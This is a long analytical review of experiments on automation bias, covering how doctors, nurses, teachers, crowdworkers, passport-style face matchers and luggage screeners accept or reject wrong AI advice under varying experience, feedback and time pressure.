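A later study of brain scans includes the missing baseline of readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, in 20 scans with and without AI markings. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only three readers in each group, the study is weak evidence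 that experience protects completely, but like Dratsch's results, it suggests that experience helps.

A false alarm gives a radiologist something to examine, but an AI that misses a cancer doesn't, and she may look less carefully as a result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. The radiologists also looked at these images less, with fewer fixations and shorter gazes. The intensive-care doctors, by contrast, had looked more at the screen when a dose was dangerous, because an alarming number attracts attention.

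### When errors are rare

The suggestions in Dratsch's main set were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial with pathologists examining lung tissue, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, put the frequency of automation bias in its purest form at about 7%.

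These figures look much milder than Dratsch's, but both studies tried to count only mistakes that the AI had caused. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating that followed a wrong suggestion, including any that the radiologist would have made alone. The 12 harmful readings in the lung trial are also 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong. That modest share is weak evidence of how well pathologists detect errors, because some of them may have misread the same slides without help.

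A tool can also improve results even if its users are poor at catching its mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with a real AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from wrong suggestions weaker, because it comes from simulated readings and other limited designs. An AI can mislead radiologists in some cases and still improve results overall if it finds enough cancers they would have missed.

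### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

One possible remedy is to train people to evaluate AI output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to assess the answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

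Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the planted-error group.

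Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. The errors did real harm, but if they didn't affect the other three cases, the doctors still got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases where the chatbot's advice was flawed.

All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether doctors who saw flawed advice did worse than they would have done on their own. It does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make doctors immune to flawed advice.

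Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

Qazi's team then tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. With help from ChatGPT-5.1, 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The signal could flag a particular answer as doubtful, which general training in scepticism cannot do. But the warnings came from other language models, so the improvement is not evidence that doctors can sense errors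 themselves.

### Doubting advice and accepting it

People may also doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine doctors to judge 21 short cases each. Every case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated it from 1 to 7, and only then learned whether it was correct.

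The participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones. They seem to have sensed something as early as the first wrong recommendation, which came fifth, after four right ones. In one of the two series of cases, the average rating fell from 5.4 for the fourth recommendation to 3.6 for the fifth, although nobody had yet told the participants that the AI could fail in this way. Even so, 16 of the 34 people in that series accepted the fifth recommendation.

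Overall, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). This gives a d′ of about 1.0, with a clear bias towards accepting (c is about +0.5). The rejections include 50 cases where participants gave no answer, all from a series with a 45-second limit. Excluding these raises d′ to about 1.1.

Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the average ratings don't show that the nurses knowingly followed bad advice. Participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. If everyone who rejected a recommendation rated it 2.3 points lower than those who accepted it, wrong recommendations would average about 0.8 points lower even if nobody accepted advice they doubted, because more people rejected the wrong ones.

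The trust measure makes this reading more likely. It averaged answers to three questions, one of which asked how likely the participant was to act on the recommendation. Participants also answered after choosing to accept or reject the recommendation, so the ratings may partly reflect that choice. To find a real gap between distrust and rejection, researchers would need to compare each person's doubt about a recommendation with what that person then did.

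There are still good reasons to think the gap exists. Someone who feels uneasy about a diagnosis may accept it because they have no better one. Participants seemed warier on cases they found difficult, giving them lower ratings overall, but an exploratory analysis suggests that their ratings on these cases distinguished less well between right and wrong advice. It also suggests that people with more than ten years' experience distinguished better.

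These results come from a small online study. The researchers recruited participants through a commercial panel and couldn't check that they were nurses or doctors. Nurses also don't usually make this kind of diagnosis by themselves.

### Forming an opinion first

Dermatologists behaved very differently in an experiment by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The 223 participants averaged about 15 years of experience. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", and could move it again after seeing the AI's rating. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the images.

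When dermatologists and the AI disagreed, the dermatologists mostly stuck to their first opinion. If they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). If they had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they still ended with a wrong answer in 1,245 of 1,384 cases (90%). They therefore rejected right advice slightly more often than wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about −0.2, so the 86% doesn't show that they could sense the AI's errors.

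Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, after they saw the advice. They would have scored 79% if they had always agreed with the AI.

The scoring slightly understates how much the dermatologists responded to advice. An answer counted as right only if the slider was clearly on the correct side, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to the middle after correct advice still counted as wrong. Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating on average, and slightly but reliably further when the advice was correct.

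Dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to adopt its correct advice, but also more likely to give up a right answer when the system was wrong. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to do either. Trust and experience therefore seem to have changed how readily the dermatologists accepted advice (their response bias) more than their ability to tell good advice from bad.

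The dermatologists' first answers also show how misleading Dratsch's comparison could be. After seeing the advice, the dermatologists were right on 70% of images when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong, a difference of 26 percentage points. About 16 of those points had nothing to do with the AI. The dermatologists' unaided answers had already been right on 67% and 51% of the same images, because the ones the AI got wrong happened to be harder. Without this baseline, the whole difference would look like damage from bad advice. The fall among Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists was 60 points, which is probably too large for harder images to explain entirely, but they may explain some of it.

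The nurses missed half of the wrong advice, far more than the dermatologists did. Choudhury and colleagues point out that Küper's dermatologists were specialists working in their own field. It may matter as much that they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas the nurses saw the case and the recommendation together. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The researchers had not expected the effect to be so clear in doctors.

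Asking people to decide first, as the intensive-care simulation did, may therefore help them resist bad AI advice, but it can also make them ignore correct advice.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People might treat an error differently simply because a machine made it. Researchers can test this by giving everybody the same wrong advice and changing only the label. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier medical experiment, led by Gaube, in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whatever the label.

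Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a larger test with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

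Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", which is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, while one who raised it to either 7 or 9 would have a gap of 1. The measure therefore captures the size of the mistake but not its direction.

When the mark was too harsh, the gap averaged 1.39 points if the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (plausible range 0.10 to 0.50). They describe this as a 22% increase, though the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the gap averaged 1.93 with a colleague's label and 1.81 with an AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

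The label had a real but small effect, moving teachers' marks by a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale. Most of the gap between their marks and the 2 the student deserved was there even when the suggested mark came from a colleague. No group graded the same exercise without a suggested mark, so it is unknown how much of that gap the suggestion caused. Some teachers may have just been generous.

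The teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, so they hardly needed to sense an error. Goulas and colleagues deliberately chose an easy task to separate people's reluctance to override an AI from their difficulty in spotting its mistakes. A teacher who left the harsh mark too low may have skipped the count (the weak form of automation bias) or counted and deferred anyway (the strong form). The marks alone don't show which happened.

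Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer more to a harsh AI, but not to a lenient one, because harshness makes a grader look competent, an idea from earlier research on how people see negative reviewers. After giving their marks, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness, sense of responsibility and understanding. In the harsh case, the researchers' statistical model attributes about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility, but these shares overlap and can't be added. In the lenient case, teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague on all five qualities, and the model links these low ratings to stricter correction.

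This explanation has a serious difficulty, because Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. It is hard to see why they would defer to the AI for its competence if they thought a colleague more competent. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The finding that harsh AI marks survived more often is fairly secure, because the researchers assigned the labels at random, but the reason for it is still unknown.

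Familiarity with technology did not obviously help. The AI label had an effect among teachers who rated their technological skills highly, but no clear effect among the others. The effect was also clearer among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those in the humanities, though the differences between some of these groups could be due to chance. On average, the teachers were mildly unwilling to let an AI grade at all, yet as a group they let its harsh marks stand more than a colleague's. Skitka's students had also followed a computer's mistakes despite having a low opinion of it.

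### Attitudes, effort and knowledge

General scepticism about AI did seem to help in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The experiment showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table appeared beside a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the workers had to say whether the figure was correct. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI, which they had no reason to connect with the task.

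People with more negative attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also raised more false objections. The researchers scored them on seven figures, four of which were wrong, so rejecting every figure would have scored 57% and accepting every figure 43%. The sceptics' higher accuracy could therefore reflect a general readiness to object, and doesn't show that they were better at telling right figures from wrong ones.

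For half of the workers, the first three figures were all correct, and for the other half, all three were wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the other seven. Perhaps they checked each figure afresh, or perhaps three examples were too few to change their opinion of AI. Nobody told them whether their first three answers had been right, so some who saw three wrong figures may not have noticed the errors. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference either.

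Workers who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence of automation bias, since these workers let more errors through. But they also made fewer false objections, and their overall accuracy was no worse. The extra work meant they had to be surer that a figure was wrong before they objected. Some presumably had doubts but didn't raise them because entering a correction was a nuisance, as some hotline staff in Allegheny County had said about disagreeing with their tool.

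Detection varied most with the type of error. Workers caught 82% of figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those that the AI had apparently taken from the wrong year or category. Anyone could find both kinds by comparing the figure with the table. Workers caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules for what should count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. These figures matched the table, so only someone who understood the rules could see that they were the wrong ones to use. Workers spent no longer on wrong figures than on right ones (54 seconds and 55), so there is no sign that the errors generally made them pause.

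Lack of knowledge also made people reject a correct answer. Companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways, and one table from BlackBerry gave both figures. The AI's figure was correct, but 79% of workers thought it was a mistake.

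## Doctors working with an AI that gradually fails

A doctor who misses one wrong suggestion might still realise, over many patients, that a system has got worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants, who classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that made more and more mistakes.

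### Forty heart sounds

The participants heard 40 recordings and decided whether each was normal or had an abnormality such as a heart murmur. They could replay a recording as often as they liked, and a screen showed a picture of the sound. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves, but told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing. Its recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture and the sound also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

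Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. Half of the participants first classified each recording without the AI, and their accuracy when doing so did not reliably change. From the second block onwards, participants did better than the AI but worse than this unaided baseline.

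All the recommendations in the last block were wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants' 58% accuracy is also the rate at which they rejected wrong recommendations. In the first block, which had a single wrong recommendation, they rejected between 10% and 21% of the right ones, depending on how many participants caught the error. Combining the two blocks gives a rough sensitivity (d′) of 1.0 to 1.5, assuming participants were equally willing to reject recommendations in both.

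A doctor could reach that level without any sense of when the machine is wrong. Someone who ignores the AI and classifies 75% of recordings correctly will reject 75% of wrong recommendations and 25% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

Six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline. The direct question may have prompted some of them, but even 37.5% is low for a system that had just been wrong ten times in a row. Anyone who realised this could have scored 100% in the last block by reversing every recommendation.

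Someone with the correct answers could have spotted the decline by the twentieth recording, because a system that is 96% accurate makes four or more mistakes in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of ten recordings. The participants could only compare the AI's judgement with their own.

### Doubting themselves first

Participants rated their confidence in each answer and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the AI. Among those who judged alone first, confidence before seeing the recommendation was reliably lower by the third block, although their unaided accuracy had not changed. Their trust in the AI was not reliably lower until the fourth block.

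Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led participants to question themselves instead of the AI. They may have sensed that something was wrong but mistakenly blamed themselves. If so, a doctor can be right to feel uneasy and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Such self-doubt is reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If she and the AI make mistakes independently, she should expect the AI to be right in 89% of their disagreements. But if the AI has deteriorated and is right only half the time, it will be right in just 25% of them. She can't see which situation she is in, only that they disagree more often, on about three of the first ten recordings and seven or eight of the last ten. That could also happen with a good AI if her own hearing or concentration were getting worse.

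The evidence for misattributed doubt is weaker than the researchers' phrase "declined faster" suggests. Confidence fell sooner than trust, but by about the same amount. On scales from 1 to 5, average confidence after seeing the recommendation fell from 3.39 to 3.04, and average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants also rated confidence ten times in each block and trust only twice, which made a small fall in confidence easier to detect than a similar fall in trust.

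The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could also have lowered confidence. In the last block, the picture and sound didn't match, which gave participants a good reason to feel less sure regardless of what the AI recommended. The design can't separate the effect of that mismatch from the effect of the AI's falling accuracy.

More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, who may doubt themselves more readily than a cardiologist would. Adjusting for experience did not change the results, but only 23% of the participants were experienced physicians.

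The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites two studies with similar results, in which wrong advice reduced clinicians' confidence in their own decisions, and one in which it did not.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess experiment in which 100 people chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the share of good suggestions dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth problem. The share of good final choices in this group fell from 70% before the drop to 21% over the next five problems, and recovered only to 33% over the last five. Their first choices showed no such fall, so they still played as well as before on their own but switched from good moves to bad ones after seeing the AI's suggestions.

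*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites the original study of these chess players as an example of a "misattribution effect", in which people confuse an AI's performance with their own. The confusion can also make people overconfident in their own performance, as it did in another experiment the paper cites, where people relied on AI advice to solve logical problems.

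*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. This change could last after they stopped using the AI.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Having some participants classify each recording alone first was a test of a remedy called cognitive forcing. It adds a step to a decision to make people think when they might otherwise accept the first plausible answer. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

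Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They asked 199 online workers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. Some workers had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These workers were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than workers who were shown the suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed some. Workers gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

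Schlicker and colleagues expected that judging before seeing the recommendation would help participants, but it did not. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, a gap of this size in one block could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that judging first did harm.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people judge less accurately when they see an incorrect AI assessment before making their own. In the experiment, 150 people read witness statements and rated the probability that a defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. In one of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were correct, compared with 37% of those who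 saw it first.

The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% of their final answers were correct, not reliably more than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's assessment from the start. Across both groups, only 25 of 150 people accepted the AI's answer, while 58 gave the right one. The other 67 chose "medium", which seems to have been a compromise between the two.

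In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, final answers were again about equally accurate whether or not people judged each case before seeing the AI's answer. The AI was wrong in three cases, and 31% of those who judged first got all three right, compared with 30% of the others. Judging first kept the AI from influencing people's initial judgement, but many abandoned that judgement once they saw that the AI disagreed.

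Küper's dermatologists also judged first, and they usually kept their right answers when the AI was wrong. But they were experienced specialists who were told their AI was 80% accurate, whereas Schlicker's participants were less experienced and were told theirs was 96% accurate. Judging first may therefore help only people who are willing to trust their own judgement over the AI's, although the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging patients' risk of violence.

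How the researchers described the AI may also have mattered. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some students that an AI was 80% correct and others that it was 20% wrong. The two descriptions mean the same thing, but students who were told it was 20% wrong followed fewer of its mistakes. Warnings only partly solved the problem. In a later experiment, people who were warned about the AI they used still made more errors than people who had no AI.

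### When people see the right answers

The heart-sound procedure gave participants no feedback on which of their answers were right. Kahneman and Klein consider such feedback essential for developing skilled intuition, so a fairer test would provide it.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people to decide whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with help from an automated assistant. Participants were given the right answer after each of 300 trials. The assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points for one group, and fell by the same steps for the other.

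Trust did not follow these changes in either group. People who started with the accurate assistant trusted it more throughout, and their own accuracy fell with the assistant's, which suggests that they kept relying on it. The images were split 51 to 49, so participants had little else to rely on. But after 50 trials at each level, they could have roughly estimated the assistant's accuracy from the feedback alone.

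### Doctors who saw their patients recover

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would learn from patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. In Experiment 1, 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

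They gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the high label and 56% of those with the low one. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The researchers count 50 as correct for both, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

In Experiment 2, another 118 doctors used a drug that did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients with the high label and 47.2 for those with the low label, when the correct answer was zero.

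The following table shows estimates of what an average doctor saw, based on how often doctors gave the drug and the recovery rates the researchers set.

| Average per doctor | Effective drug, high label | Effective drug, low label | Useless drug, high label | Useless drug, low label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Of these, recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
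| Patients not treated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Of these, recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

### How a label creates its own evidence

With the effective drug, about 19 of an average doctor's 30 high-label patients recovered, but only 14 of the 30 low-label patients did. The doctors caused this difference themselves by giving the low-label group less of a drug that worked, but anyone comparing the totals would think the AI was right. The early twentieth-century physician who infected his patients while checking for typhoid confirmed his predictions in a similar way.

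On average, the doctors were almost exactly right about the drug's effect on patients with the low label. They overrated it for the other patients, perhaps because they treated nearly all of them and saw only about three go untreated. A doctor who looks only at the treated patients in this group sees 70% recover, which is very close to the rating the doctors gave.

The doctors' choices about the useless drug could change how often a recovery followed a dose, but not how many patients recovered. A recovery followed a dose about 16 times among patients with the high label and eight times among the others. People tend to overrate a treatment when they see many such coincidences, an error psychologists call a causal illusion.

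An earlier study supports the idea that people's choices shape what they learn. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, gave 99 internet users a similar task with the effective drug. They told a randomly assigned group that the budget was tight and the rest that it was ample, although everyone could afford to treat all 60 patients. People with the tight budget gave fewer doses to patients with the low label and rated the drug as less effective for those patients. In a statistical model, the number of doses explained the budget's whole effect on these ratings.

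But the choice of whom to treat doesn't explain everything. People with the ample budget treated both groups at similar rates and still rated the drug as less effective for patients with the low label. With the useless drug in 2026, an average doctor saw about eight of 11 treated low-label patients recover, and 13 of 19 untreated ones. This reasonably fair comparison showed no benefit, yet the doctors rated the drug at 47.

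### A failure to learn or reasonable deference?

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the invented disease, and doctors learn to work within established classifications unless they have strong grounds to challenge them. The researchers also did not tell the doctors whether anyone had validated the system.

Sixty patients also provide little evidence. In Experiment 1, an average doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With numbers that small, chance can easily hide a difference of 20 percentage points in recovery rates. A doctor who trusted the label at the start could reasonably have kept believing that it meant something.

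The ratings of the useless drug are much harder to defend in this way, because nothing the doctors saw suggested such a large benefit. But the AI may not have caused most of that mistake, since people also overrate useless treatments without an AI when most patients get better anyway. The difference of about 20 points between the two labels is better evidence of the AI's influence.

In Experiment 1, neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was detectably affected how often they gave the drug.

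None of the doctors saw a correct classification, so there is no way to calculate their sensitivity. If other doctors had seen labels that did predict recovery, the gap between their ratings of the drug for the two groups might have been much larger. That would have meant that outcomes influence doctors' judgement, even if 60 patients were too few to overcome a wrong label.

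## Face matching and luggage screening against the clock

People in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked, but many workers who use automated advice have to hurry. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. An air-defence crew may have about a minute. Experiments that change only the time limit can show whether haste makes people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

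### Two ways a deadline can act

A deadline can lower a person's sensitivity (d′), which is the ability to tell a machine's mistakes from its correct answers. A passport officer who sees a photo for two seconds takes in fewer details than one who studies it for ten, so she has less evidence for judging the machine's answer. A deadline can also shift her response bias, making her readier to accept the machine's answer even if she sees just as much as before, perhaps because disagreeing takes time.

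Suppose an officer accepts 20% of a machine's wrong answers when she has plenty of time and 40% when she is in a hurry. The table shows how either mechanism could produce this rise. The machine can only answer "same person" or "different people", so whenever she rejects a wrong answer, her own answer is right.

| Officer | Accepts wrong answers | Rejects right answers | d′ | Her mistakes per 1,000 if the machine errs 10% of the time | Her mistakes per 1,000 if it errs 50% of the time |
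|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 20% | 10% | 2.1 | 110 | 150 |
| Hurried, has less evidence | 40% | 24% | 0.9 | 260 | 322 |
| Hurried, readier to accept | 40% | 3% | 2.1 | 68 | 215 |

To tell the two hurried officers apart, a supervisor would have to count the right answers they reject as well as the errors they accept. An officer with too little evidence needs more time or better pictures, while one who has become too ready to accept may need an easier way to object.

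Time pressure can reduce an officer's mistakes by making her more willing to accept the machine's answers. If the machine errs 10% of the time, she makes fewer mistakes than she did with plenty of time because she rejects fewer correct answers. But she makes more mistakes if the machine is wrong half the time.

### Two seconds to compare two faces

Hua and colleagues showed 129 American adults, recruited online, 78 pairs of unfamiliar faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The faces stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then answered again. They had unlimited time to answer but could not look at the faces again. The system was right on 92.3% of the pairs, and the researchers told participants this. It made two mistakes at each time limit.

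| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Answers changed | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

The figures before advice are derived from the averages Hua and colleagues report. Participants gave worse answers with less time, even before they saw any advice, which shows that the shorter time gave them less evidence.

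Participants also changed more answers when they had less time. Hua and colleagues point out that worse first answers conflict more often with an accurate system, so people have more chances to switch. The published figures imply that participants switched in slightly under half of these conflicts after ten seconds and in about half after two. The data therefore show much more clearly that participants had less evidence to judge by than that they were more willing to accept advice.

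The researchers had expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's mistakes. The last column of the table shows a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes per person at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with a different set of faces, which participants found easier, showed the same pattern, also without reaching significance.

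At every speed, participants were poor at recognising the system's mistakes. Judging by the totals, they rejected about 26% of its wrong answers and 17% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3 and a strong bias towards accepting its answers (c of about +0.8). They corrected roughly 200 of its errors but overturned roughly 1,550 of its right answers. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 92.3%.

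The choice of errors partly explains this. The researchers made the simulated system fail on pairs that were difficult for a real face recognition program. These pairs were also difficult for people, who seem to have judged only about 44% of them correctly before seeing the advice. People can't catch many of a machine's errors if they have trouble with the same faces.

Participants also could not check a disputed answer because the faces were no longer visible. They seem to have relied on how sure they felt. When they had guessed, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of pairs when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. When they had answered "definitely", they switched on about 7% in both cases. Doubt made them more likely to follow the system but did not help them tell when it was wrong.

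### Searching bags with a mediocre aid

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other five. Participants moved a small window over each image with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much they searched. For half of the bags, participants also had advice from an automated aid that was right 85% of the time. Most of its mistakes were false alarms.

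The group with ten seconds judged 90.4% of the bags correctly, compared with 83.7% for the group with five. The ten-second group also had a higher d′, a measure of how well people separated dangerous bags from harmless ones (2.8 versus 2.0). *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* likewise describes a consistent trade-off between speed and accuracy in research on visual search.

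The hurried group were also less inclined to report a weapon, so most of their extra mistakes were missed weapons. Part of this shift may come from the scoring, because running out of time counted as finding nothing.

The aid did not make up for the lost time. Participants were slightly less accurate with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the hurried group relied on it more. Participants with the aid searched less of the harmless bags before stopping. The researchers combined results for bags where the aid was right and bags where it was wrong, so they can't show whether hurried participants caught fewer of its mistakes.

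### When following the machine in a hurry makes sense

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises a more encouraging result that Rice and Keller reported in 2009. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better.

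Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, also varied the reliability of the aid in a simulated drone search for targets. Time pressure made people depend on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not, as in the invented example of the passport officer.

Several differences could explain why the luggage experiment found no such benefit. Rieger and colleagues note that the earlier studies set much tighter deadlines, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their aid was also less accurate than unaided participants, so people had little to gain from following it. By contrast, the aid in *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a follow-up to Rice and Keller's work, was right 95% of the time. Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure helped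 less when targets were easy to find, presumably because people needed the aid less.

A later experiment also suggests that the quality of the aid matters. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) used a simulated medical search task. Time pressure made people less accurate when they worked alone, but a highly reliable aid reduced this loss of accuracy.

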